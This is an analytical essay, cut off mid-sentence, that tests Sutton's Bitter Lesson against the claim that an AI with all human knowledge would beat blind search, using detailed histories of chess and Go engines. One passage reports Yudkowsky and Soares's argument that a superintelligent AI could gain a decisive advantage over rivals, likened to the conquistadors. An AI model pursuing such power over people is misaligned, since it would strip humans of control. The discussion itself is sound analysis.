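# The bitter lesson: does the success of general search and learning count against an AI armed with all human knowledge?

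## The argument and the claim it is tested against

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from seventy years of artificial intelligence research that general methods that use ever more computation beat systems built on researchers' own expertise by a wide margin. Sutton is a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. His essay advises researchers on where to put their effort, but it also bears on whether an AI with all human knowledge would have a decisive edge over a rival that only tries things and keeps what works, as evolution does. If methods that rely on computation keep beating those that rely on human knowledge, the AI might not have that edge.

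Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Search means generating candidate solutions and scoring them. A chess program searches when it plays out possible moves and replies and compares the resulting positions. Each candidate tried and scored is a trial. Learning means using data or experience to adjust a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it performs better. Search and learning can both use almost any amount of compute, since there are always more candidates to try and more examples to practise on.

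### Sutton's chain of reasoning

The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, and Sutton takes this to be the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. That compounds to a factor of about 7.6 over a five-year project and more than 3,000 over twenty years. Investment has grown too, so the compute used in the largest training runs has risen faster, by a factor of about four a year over the last decade.

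Most researchers, according to Sutton, have worked as if compute were constant. On that assumption the obvious way to improve a chess program is to tell it more about chess. He sums up the result in four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains plateau, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
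4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

His evidence is four cases: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton gives several reasons why the gains from encoding human knowledge should plateau. Time that researchers spend encoding expertise is time away from methods that use compute, and they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Handwritten knowledge also complicates a program, which makes it harder to take advantage of more compute. More fundamentally, Sutton holds that our ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents are endlessly complex, and that no simple handwritten scheme will capture them. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) offers a more practical explanation from research on language. Projects such as FrameNet and PropBank depended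 on people to annotate sentences by hand, and annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent. The stock of knowledge could therefore grow only in step with human labour, while compute grew exponentially.

Sutton concludes from this history that designers should build in only the general methods that let a system find and capture complexity for itself. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This prescription goes some way beyond the four observations. Someone could accept that handwritten rules lost to search and learning without agreeing that future agents should contain no human discoveries at all.

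### The claim on the other side

The idea that knowledge beats search is older than Sutton's essay and has a good argument behind it. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon described problem solving as generating candidates and testing them. If the solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no system can do better than random search, however intelligent it is. If the solutions follow a pattern, a system that can detect it will generate good candidates early and skip most of the rest.

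One of their examples is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 tiles, each the size of two squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? A searcher could try every arrangement, with what Newell and Simon call heavenly patience. Or it could notice that the missing corners have the same colour, while every tile must cover one square of each colour, so that no arrangement can work. One piece of insight replaces the entire search. (Newell and Simon also thought brute force an unpromising route to good chess, which turned out less well.)

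*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) turned this into a programme for the whole field. Its "Knowledge Principle" holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. Its main example was DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N has 42,867,912 candidate structures on topological grounds alone. The rules of chemical valence cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb about mass spectra and some basic chemistry cut them to 1,074,648, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left exactly one. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one could speed up a blind search by the same factor either by building a machine with 43 million processors or by talking to some chemists.

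That example gives some support to both sides. If hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year, it takes about 43 years to provide a factor of 43 million, whereas anyone working in 1965 could ask the chemists immediately. However, those 43 years have since passed. The largest single cut came from rules that interpret a new measurement, so part of the credit belongs to the data.

DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry was typed in by people, and Sutton's history counts against that kind of expertise. The claim tested here is about a different kind of machine, an AI that has all recorded human knowledge and can also do research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building on the results. The claim is that such an AI would far outdo evolution, or any other blind search, at finding things that work. Blind search here means trying candidates with no prior knowledge of the field, guided only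 by the rules and the candidates' scores.

Natural selection is the standard example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has made the most detailed case for its weakness. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, starts from two results in population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of size *N*, then

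- the chance that it spreads at all is about 2*s*;
- if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everyone.

A mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage, which is large, has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes about 768 generations if it does. Adaptations with several parts are harder to evolve, because a part that is useful only alongside another gives almost no advantage until the other is common. Yudkowsky points out that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

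*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument to AI. In the giraffe, the nerve that links the brain to the throat runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart, and back up, a route of about fifteen feet. Rerouting it would take several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others, so natural selection does not produce them. An engineer can see the problem and start again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between natural selection and deliberate design to widen greatly once AIs are better designers than humans and can do the same thinking hundreds of thousands of times faster.

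This is a strong case against natural selection as a designer, but a weaker one against blind search in general. Much of evolution's slowness comes from the time animals take to breed, and a search on a computer doesn't have that delay. One reader made nearly this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, saying that a dumb method may be worth using if each test uses few enough resources. Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, objects that researchers make evolution look dumber than it is when they reduce it to brute force acting on mutations, and that code spreads between machines far faster than genes spread through a species.

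The claim is also that finding things faster would give the AI a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could not stop it from getting its way. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another supplement to the same book, suggests that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might be enough, and cites the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent. Someone could believe that a knowledgeable AI would search far better than evolution and still doubt that it would gain such an advantage.

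### How human knowledge gets into a machine

Much of the apparent conflict between Sutton and this claim comes from the word "knowledge", which covers at least three arrangements.

**Built-in knowledge** is expertise that designers write into a system as rules, features or structure. DENDRAL's valence rules are an example.

**Learned human knowledge** is what a system takes in by training on things people made, such as texts, game records or labelled images. The most important case is the language model, a neural network (a large mesh of adjustable numbers) that learns to predict text. Nobody programs chemistry into it, but to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well, it has to learn a good deal of chemistry. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's models can memorise large parts of the internet.

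**Consulted knowledge** is material that a system looks up or is given while it works on a task, such as a manual, a database or a paper published last week. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds.

The approaches that lose in Sutton's four cases relied on built-in knowledge. Chess programmers wrote down principles of chess, and speech researchers wrote down facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Some of the winning game programs learned without any human games, but the speech and vision systems that overtook the handwritten ones trained on large collections of recordings and pictures that people had transcribed or labelled. These systems still used human knowledge, but a general method extracted it from data. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* gives a similar account of the statistical turn in language research,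 in which human annotation went into the training sets and running the system then required only computation.

So Sutton's record is mainly evidence about built-in knowledge, while the claim about an all-knowing AI rests on knowledge the system learns or consults. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says that as computing scales up, *we* will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them. The designer's knowledge loses its value, but how much the system itself should know about proteins is a separate question. Sutton's closing demand doesn't fit this division neatly, since a language model learns its knowledge but still contains what we have discovered, and he later expressed doubts about language models on related grounds.

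### Blind search and learning from scratch

The phrase "without human knowledge" is ambiguous too. It can describe a system that never knows anything about its field, or one that starts with no knowledge of it and then learns.

In noughts and crosses, a blind searcher could write down a complete strategy, with a move for every possible position, play a few hundred games with it and record how often it wins. It would then change some of the moves at random, play again and keep whichever version did better. Only the win rate counts, so this method ignores how each game unfolded and credits a winning strategy even for moves that never came up.

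A learner can begin in the same ignorance and do something else. It keeps a table with one number for every position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there. A won position gets 1, a lost or drawn one gets 0, and every other position starts at 0.5, which amounts to a shrug. As it plays, it nudges the number for each position towards the number for the position that followed:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [V(next) − V(now)]

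Here V is the estimate and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads backwards through the table until the early positions have sensible values too. By then the table contains a lot of knowledge about noughts and crosses, which the program uses to choose which moves to try instead of searching blindly.

For harder games, a neural network replaces the table, and the program usually plays against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Suppose such a program beats one trained on human games. Researchers measure such results in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75% and a 400-point lead about 91%. No lead, however large, can show that a program plays better without knowledge, because the winner has also learned plenty about the game, though from playing it rather than from people.

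Sutton's "search and learning" covers both procedures and much in between. Genewein and colleagues read the bitter lesson as an argument about search, and add that giving more compute to naive brute force fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. They credit the breakthroughs to search made more efficient by better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, and learned estimates of value like the table above.

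### From "hand-built systems lost" to "knowledge gives no decisive edge"

Several more premises are needed to get from Sutton's history to the conclusion that an AI with all human knowledge would have no decisive edge over blind search. Sutton states few of them, and he didn't need to, since he was writing about research strategy.

1. *Learned and consulted knowledge fare like built-in knowledge.* What happened to handwritten rules will also happen to what a system absorbs from a library or looks up in one.
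2. *The winners did without knowledge.* They neither took it in from human data nor worked it out for themselves along the way.
3. *Compute catches up in time.* Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, complains in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years, or twenty, or a hundred.
4. *Trials stay cheap and easy to score.* A chess program finds out at once whether it has won. Whoever tests a drug or a bridge waits longer and pays more.
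5. *Knowledge gets in the way of compute.* Sutton says that in practice the two tend to conflict, though they need not, and the conflict he describes is largely over researchers' time. If a knowledgeable system can use extra compute as well as a blind one can, cheaper compute helps both.
6. *A lead that closes eventually is not decisive.* Nothing irreversible happens while the blind searcher is still behind.

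The opposing claim also depends on two assumptions. The first is that knowledge can save a great deal of search on problems nobody has solved yet. Recorded knowledge is thinnest on those problems, and Newell and Simon warned that a system that runs out of knowledge again faces large amounts of search. The second assumption is that the time saved turns into power over rivals, who may have the same recorded knowledge.

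## Chess: deep search against hand-written evaluation

Chess is the first of Sutton's four cases and the easiest to measure, because players have had Elo ratings for decades and many old programs still run. Sutton writes that massive, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, did search on an enormous scale, but it also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge.

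### How a chess program searches

To choose a move, a program looks at each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. At some depth, measured in plies (single moves by one side), it stops and scores the positions it has reached, high if White stands well and low if Black does. Then it works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. This procedure, called minimax, finds the best move if the scores of the final positions are right.

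Much of that work is unnecessary. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The program examines A first and finds that Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and +5. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +3. The program then tries one reply to B and finds that it leads to −1. B is therefore worth at most −1, which is worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies to B.

Alpha-beta pruning does this throughout the tree. The program tracks alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It abandons a position as soon as the search shows that the position's value lies outside those limits. The move it picks is as good as the one full minimax would pick.

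A typical chess position offers about 35 moves. Eight plies therefore lead to 35⁸ final positions, about 2.25 trillion. If the program always looks at the best move first, alpha-beta needs only

2 × 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249

of them. The exponent halves because proving that a move is good means checking every reply by the opponent but only one good answer to each. There are 35⁴ lines in which White sticks to its best moves while Black tries everything, and another 35⁴ with the roles reversed. The single line in which both play their best belongs to both groups, hence the −1.

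That reduces the work by a factor of about 750,000 with no loss of quality. The saving disappears if the moves are searched in the worst possible order. Programs get a good order partly from earlier, shallower searches and partly from rules of thumb, such as trying captures first. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reports that with such enhancements most strong programs come within a small constant factor of the ideal. Alpha-beta is not specific to chess, so Sutton can fairly count it as a general method. But people discovered it, and at eight plies it can help as much as making the computer about 750,000 times faster.

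Besides search, a chess program needs an evaluation, an estimate of who stands better in an unfinished game. Hardly any game is over after eight plies, so a program that recognised only wins, losses and draws could search trillions of positions and have almost no basis for choosing between them. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes two chess authors who disagree over whether a player should judge a position first or start calculating, and calls this a pseudo-debate from a computer scientist's point of view, since a program obviously needs both.

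Writing the evaluation by hand is hard, for much the same reason Sutton gives. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder and once asked a strong player why a move it kept making was bad, hoping to turn the answer into code. The player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

### How much chess was in Deep Blue?

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Belle was Ken Thompson's chess machine at Bell Labs, the computer world champion of the early 1980s.

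A rough calculation shows why relying on faster search was sensible. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote the Deep Blue team's planning estimate of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed. Ken Thompson thought Belle had played at about 2300. Three tenfold increases would take it to 2900, slightly above Kasparov's rating of about 2850. If the estimate holds over that range, speed alone was enough to reach Kasparov's level, and Sutton's description is about right.

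But Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was much more than a faster Belle. As Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu described in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*, it had 480 special chips spread over 30 computers and searched 100 to 200 million positions a second. (Schaeffer puts Kasparov at two a second.) In three minutes it typically reached about 12 plies, and it went much deeper along lines that looked critical. Without pruning, a 12-ply search would have taken it about 850 years per move.

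The chips evaluated a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others involved complicated judgements about king safety or pawn structure. The designers wanted to include every evaluation term in the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers, and they treated chip speed as secondary. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played test games to find faults. He also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, with help from three other grandmasters. The machine could also draw on statistics from 700,000 recorded games and on databases that gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

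Most of this was built-in knowledge, and the game records and endgame tables were consulted knowledge. It is hard to say how much search and knowledge each contributed, because both increased between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, and a six-game match is too short to measure much. An earlier version of Deep Blue lost 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, which Deep Blue won 3½–2½, the team increased the chips from 216 to 480 and the patterns from about 6,400 to 8,000, some of which addressed problems in the 1996 games. The designers considered the large search, its uneven depth and the complex evaluation all critical.

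In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win a pawn to place its pieces better, and Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. Klein points out that ordinary chess programs released in 1997 could find the same move, and that Kasparov later wrote that he owed the Deep Blue team an apology. The move seemed to require human judgement, but it came from a search that scored the positions it reached with a handwritten evaluation.

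Sutton is right that Deep Blue differed from earlier machines mostly in how much it searched. Its success counts against the hope that a program could rely on knowledge and examine only a few well-chosen positions, as people do. We can infer little from it about how a machine with no chess knowledge would have done, because nobody entered one.

### Trading search against knowledge

Researchers can better separate the effects of search and evaluation by making a program play handicapped copies of itself. Ken Thompson did this with Belle in the early 1980s, varying how many plies each version searched. In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against one that looked one ply further. The three-ply version scored only four points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the average gain from an extra ply, over depths of three to eight, was 246 Elo. In a second experiment, every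 version from four to nine plies played every other, and the gain was 217 Elo per ply.

With good pruning, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by roughly the square root of 35, or about six. A gain of 200 Elo per ply therefore equals about 260 Elo for ten times the compute. Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same rate across programs from 1957 to 2019, where ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points. Steady progress in chess thus requires exponentially growing compute, which programmers had for decades.

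In 1990, Berliner and colleagues varied knowledge as well as search depth. They made a version of their chess machine Hitech with less chess knowledge, called Lotech, and had every version of both, searching from four to nine plies deep, play one another in 1,056 games. An extra ply gained Hitech 195 rating points on average and Lotech 232. Taken at face value, Lotech closed the gap by 37 points per ply, so deeper search was gradually replacing the missing knowledge, as someone who trusts in compute would hope.

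*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) describes a trade-off between search and knowledge. A program with perfect knowledge would not need to search, and one that could search to the end of every game would not need knowledge. Every real program for an interesting game falls somewhere in between. The paper tests a model of this trade-off on chess, Othello and checkers, and concludes that the steady gains from deeper search in chess were misleading and came from peculiarities of the game and the programs. A companion paper, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997), contrasts chess, where a program searching one ply deeper scored roughly 80% of the points, with Othello and checkers, where each further ply helped less. It attributes the chess result to programs blundering so often, over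 such long games, that the deeper searcher always had plenty of chances to profit.

Heinz (2000) argues in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that all these experiments were too small. By his formula, if a program scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true expected score runs from 56% to 94%, which is a lead of between about 40 and nearly 480 Elo points. The comparison between Hitech and Lotech is only suggestive, because it had 16 games per pairing.

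Heinz then ran a proper test with Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs at the time. He ran seven matches, totaling 14,650 games, each between two versions of the program, one of which searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Experiment | Program | Depths (plies) | Games per pairing | Elo gain per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Thompson, 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| Condon and Ken Thompson, 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
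| Berliner and colleagues, 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| Berliner and colleagues, 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| Junghanns and colleagues, 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 80 | about 200 |
| Heinz, 2000 | Fritz 6 | 5–12 | 1,050–3,000 | 169 at seven plies, 84 at twelve |

This time the returns clearly diminished. As depth increased, the deeper version won less and drew more, with draws rising from 30.5% of games to 52.4%, but it didn't lose more often. A later test with the engine Houdini 3, over a wider range, found that searching 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000 added 303 Elo, while searching four million instead of two million added 79. Some of the decline comes from the Elo scale itself, because two very strong players draw most of their games however much one of them has improved. The gains didn't stop altogether in either test.

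### Stockfish and the end of the handwritten evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed for well over a decade, and it has won most of the recent engine championships. Until 2020 its evaluation was a descendant of Deep Blue's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the 2016 version, which their self-taught program AlphaZero beat in a match. The evaluation had the form

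v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each *f* is a feature that people chose and each *w* is its weight. The features included material, the mobility of the pieces, pawn structure, the safety of the king and a bonus for having both bishops. The programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an alternative to the hand-written evaluation, an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE). Its inputs were little more than where each piece stands. A single move changes only a few of them, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, and the network runs fast on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without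 running one.

In 2020 Stockfish itself ran most of those searches, using its handwritten evaluation, so the first networks learned human chess knowledge indirectly. Later networks have trained mostly on data from Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play.

The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, but the program still became much stronger. Early tests put the gain at 80 Elo or more, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, while Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported about 100. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, though Stockfish's release note credits some of that gain to retuning the rest of the program. The gap kept growing, and the handwritten evaluation was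 about 250 points weaker than the network when the developers deleted it in August 2023, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

This is close to the pattern Sutton describes, in which decades of careful handwritten knowledge are followed by a plateau and then a learned replacement. But the improvement came from better knowledge rather than more search. Both versions used the same alpha-beta search, and the new one won while examining half as many positions because the knowledge in its trained network evaluated each position better than the human-written rules had.

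People still write much of the rest of the program. Deciding which moves to search deeply and which to skip remains a matter of handmade heuristics in the 2026 versions:

- **Null-move pruning.** The program lets one side pass. If that side is still doing very well, it assumes a real move would do at least as well and cuts the line short. This fails in *zugzwang*, where having to move is a disadvantage, so the code contains safeguards for such positions.
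- **Futility pruning.** Near the end of a line, the program skips moves that could not plausibly make up the deficit.
- **Late move reductions.** Moves that come late in the order, and so look unpromising, get a shallower search unless they turn out surprisingly well.
- **Singular extensions.** If one move looks far better than all the alternatives, the program searches it more deeply.
- **Quiescence search.** Before evaluating a position, the program plays out captures, so that it doesn't count a queen that is about to disappear.

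Unlike alpha-beta, most of these can miss the best move, because they rely on assumptions about chess that are usually right but not always. Developers have also brought human choices back into the evaluation. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added "threat inputs", which give the network information about attacks between pieces that it would otherwise have to work out from their positions. That release was up to 46 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17. Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, revised the threat inputs and gained up to 44 Elo more.

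The developers test such ideas on Fishtest instead of relying on their own judgement. Fishtest is a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed program against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games, and the developers keep the changes that win. The selection is done by large-scale trial, but the ideas come from people who know a lot about chess programs. Stockfish thus uses compute to sort good handwritten ideas from bad ones, and it can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, although Sutton worried that handwritten knowledge would make it harder to use more compute.

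### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Thompson and colleagues report that differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs between 1957 and 2019. This is a correlation. Hardware and software both improved fairly steadily over that period, so a comparison with compute alone attributes to compute much of the progress that programmers made.

Running new programs on old hardware, or old programs on new hardware, better separates the gains from software and hardware. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, took Stockfish 8, which still had a handwritten evaluation, and limited the number of positions it could search on a modern computer to match the speed of older machines. It would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, a desktop computer available in 1994, whereas Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer. Hippke estimates that better software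 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. The small memory of a real 486 might have caused trouble, but that would hardly remove so large a factor.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed testing old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Programmers write for the machines they have, so an old program may waste the power of a new computer, and a new program may be poorly suited to an old one. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the first of these tests. His first attempt matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how far behind Rebel was.

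Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo, which is half the gap between the versions on an independent rating list and 30% of the larger gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concludes that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress and software for the rest. He used only games of 30 seconds or less, so longer ones might give a somewhat different split.

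Other estimates are similar, but attribute slightly more of the progress to hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* cites a 2013 study of six fields, including chess, in which better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. More recently, chess software has improved quickly. Stockfish 17, from 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than the 2021 version at about the same quality. If the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.5 a year over that period, the same money would buy less than four times as much compute at the end.

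The shares of progress due to hardware and software also depend on the level of play. Christiano looked at what it would have taken to win the 1995 computer chess world championship. Software from about twenty years later could have won on roughly a fiftieth of the winner's compute, but hardware from that later period would have cut the cost of the same compute by a factor of far more than a thousand. Hardware therefore mattered more at the 1995 level. Software mattered more at the level of the best programs of 2015, because the old software could hardly have reached that level on any amount of hardware.

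Christiano's fiftyfold saving is one measure of what advance knowledge is worth. If compute gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, the saving gives a team with two decades of other people's discoveries about a ten-year lead over rivals who wait for cheaper compute and learn nothing in the meantime.

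## Go: self-play with and without human games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built superhuman Go programs with and without human games and played them against each other. There was no similar test in chess in 1997, because nobody entered a machine without chess knowledge. In Go, the program built without human games won, and this is the best single piece of evidence for Sutton's view that AI systems should discover things for themselves.

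In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround. White moves second and typically gets 7.5 extra points as compensation.

### Why alpha-beta failed in Go

A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, an eight-ply alpha-beta search would have to score

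2 × 250⁴ − 1 ≈ 7.8 billion

final positions, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. That is a lot, but Deep Blue could have got through them in about 40 seconds if its chips had been able to score Go positions as fast as chess positions. The number of moves was therefore only part of the problem.

The other difficulty was evaluating positions. A chess program can estimate roughly who is winning by counting the pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and the evaluation depends on which groups will survive. Their survival can depend on a fight that lasts dozens of moves, or on a single stone at the far end of the board. Programmers never managed to write rules that evaluated this well, and without such rules a deep search was of little use.

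### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programmers found a way round this in 2006. A program can estimate who is ahead in an unfinished position by playing the game out from there with fast, partly random moves and seeing who wins. One such playout, called a rollout, gives almost no information, but the average of thousands is a usable estimate. Monte Carlo tree search uses these averages to decide which moves to examine next. Each simulation has four steps:

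1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down through the tree of positions it has already examined, always choosing the move that looks most worth another visit.
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. It estimates who is winning there.
4. It passes the estimate back up the path and updates the average result of every move along it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most. It searches promising lines more deeply than others, whereas plain alpha-beta searches every line it cannot rule out to the same depth.

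The first step needs a rule for balancing moves that have done well against moves the program has barely tried. DeepMind's programs pick the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average result so far and U is a bonus:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the prior probability, an initial estimate of how likely the move is to be good. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

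Suppose the program has made 100 visits and c is 1. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average result of 0.20, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.06, and its total is 0.26. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average result of 0.10, so its bonus is 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.20, and its total is 0.30. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average so far. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search returns to A if B's average stays lower.

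*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, DeepMind, 2017) reports that programs of this kind reached strong amateur level. They still relied on a good deal of handwritten Go expertise to choose sensible moves in the rollouts and to guide the tree search.

DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced most of that expertise with two neural networks. The policy network, which supplies the priors, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. The value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a position. AlphaGo also kept the rollouts and a few handwritten features. Although its training began with human games, AlphaGo made Go a famous victory for search and learning in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

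### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero, described in the 2017 paper, uses no human games, rollouts or handwritten features. Its single network takes as input the stones on the board now and over the last few moves. It outputs **p**, a probability for every move, and *v*, an estimate between −1 and +1 of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

The network starts with random parameters, so the program begins by playing at random. It then repeats a loop:

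1. **The network proposes.** For each position it reaches, the search gets priors from **p** and an estimate of the result from *v*.
2. **The search improves on the proposal.** After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program works out what share of the visits each move received. These shares form a new set of probabilities, **π**, which usually favours much stronger moves than **p** did.
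3. **The game supplies a result.** The program chooses its moves according to **π**, for both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **The network learns.** Training adjusts the parameters to bring **p** closer to **π** and *v* closer to *z*, and the improved network guides the next round of searches.

The network thus learns to guess without searching what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better guesses. Training on the real results of games ties the network's judgements to who actually wins. At first it can judge only positions near the end of a game, but it gradually learns to judge earlier ones, much as values spread backwards through the noughts-and-crosses table.

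Training minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network rates a position at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
- **−π·log p** measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. For each move, multiply the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, then add up the results and change the sign. If the search splits two moves 70–30 and the network splits them 50–50, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also says 70–30.
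- **c‖θ‖²** is a small penalty on large parameters. θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant, here 0.0001 (unrelated to the c in the search formula). The penalty discourages the network from memorising its training games.

The program also mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network assigns a low probability. A new version of the network takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version.

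AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. By the end it had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it preferred some variations that nobody had known. It is as clear an example as any of a system that can discover things as we can. Its search was not blind, though, because what it had learned about Go soon determined which moves it examined.

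### What were the human games worth?

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. This network played better at first. After 72 hours it predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not seen, a record at the time, and it was better than the self-taught network at predicting the moves and results of professional games. But the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training.

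In Go, the lead from human games lasted less than a day, but overcoming it took a lot of computing. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move, come to about 1.6 trillion simulations over three days, or about half a trillion on the first day at a steady pace. The human-trained network needed none of these, because people had already played its games. Silver and colleagues remark that humankind built up its knowledge of Go over millions of games and thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero also needed millions of games, but it could play them in three days because each took little more than a minute of computing and a great many ran at once.

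The experiment compares imitation with practice, since the human-trained network never played against itself. A program could also study human games first and practise afterwards. AlphaGo Master, an unpublished DeepMind program that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, did just that. DeepMind matched AlphaGo Zero against both Master and AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol:

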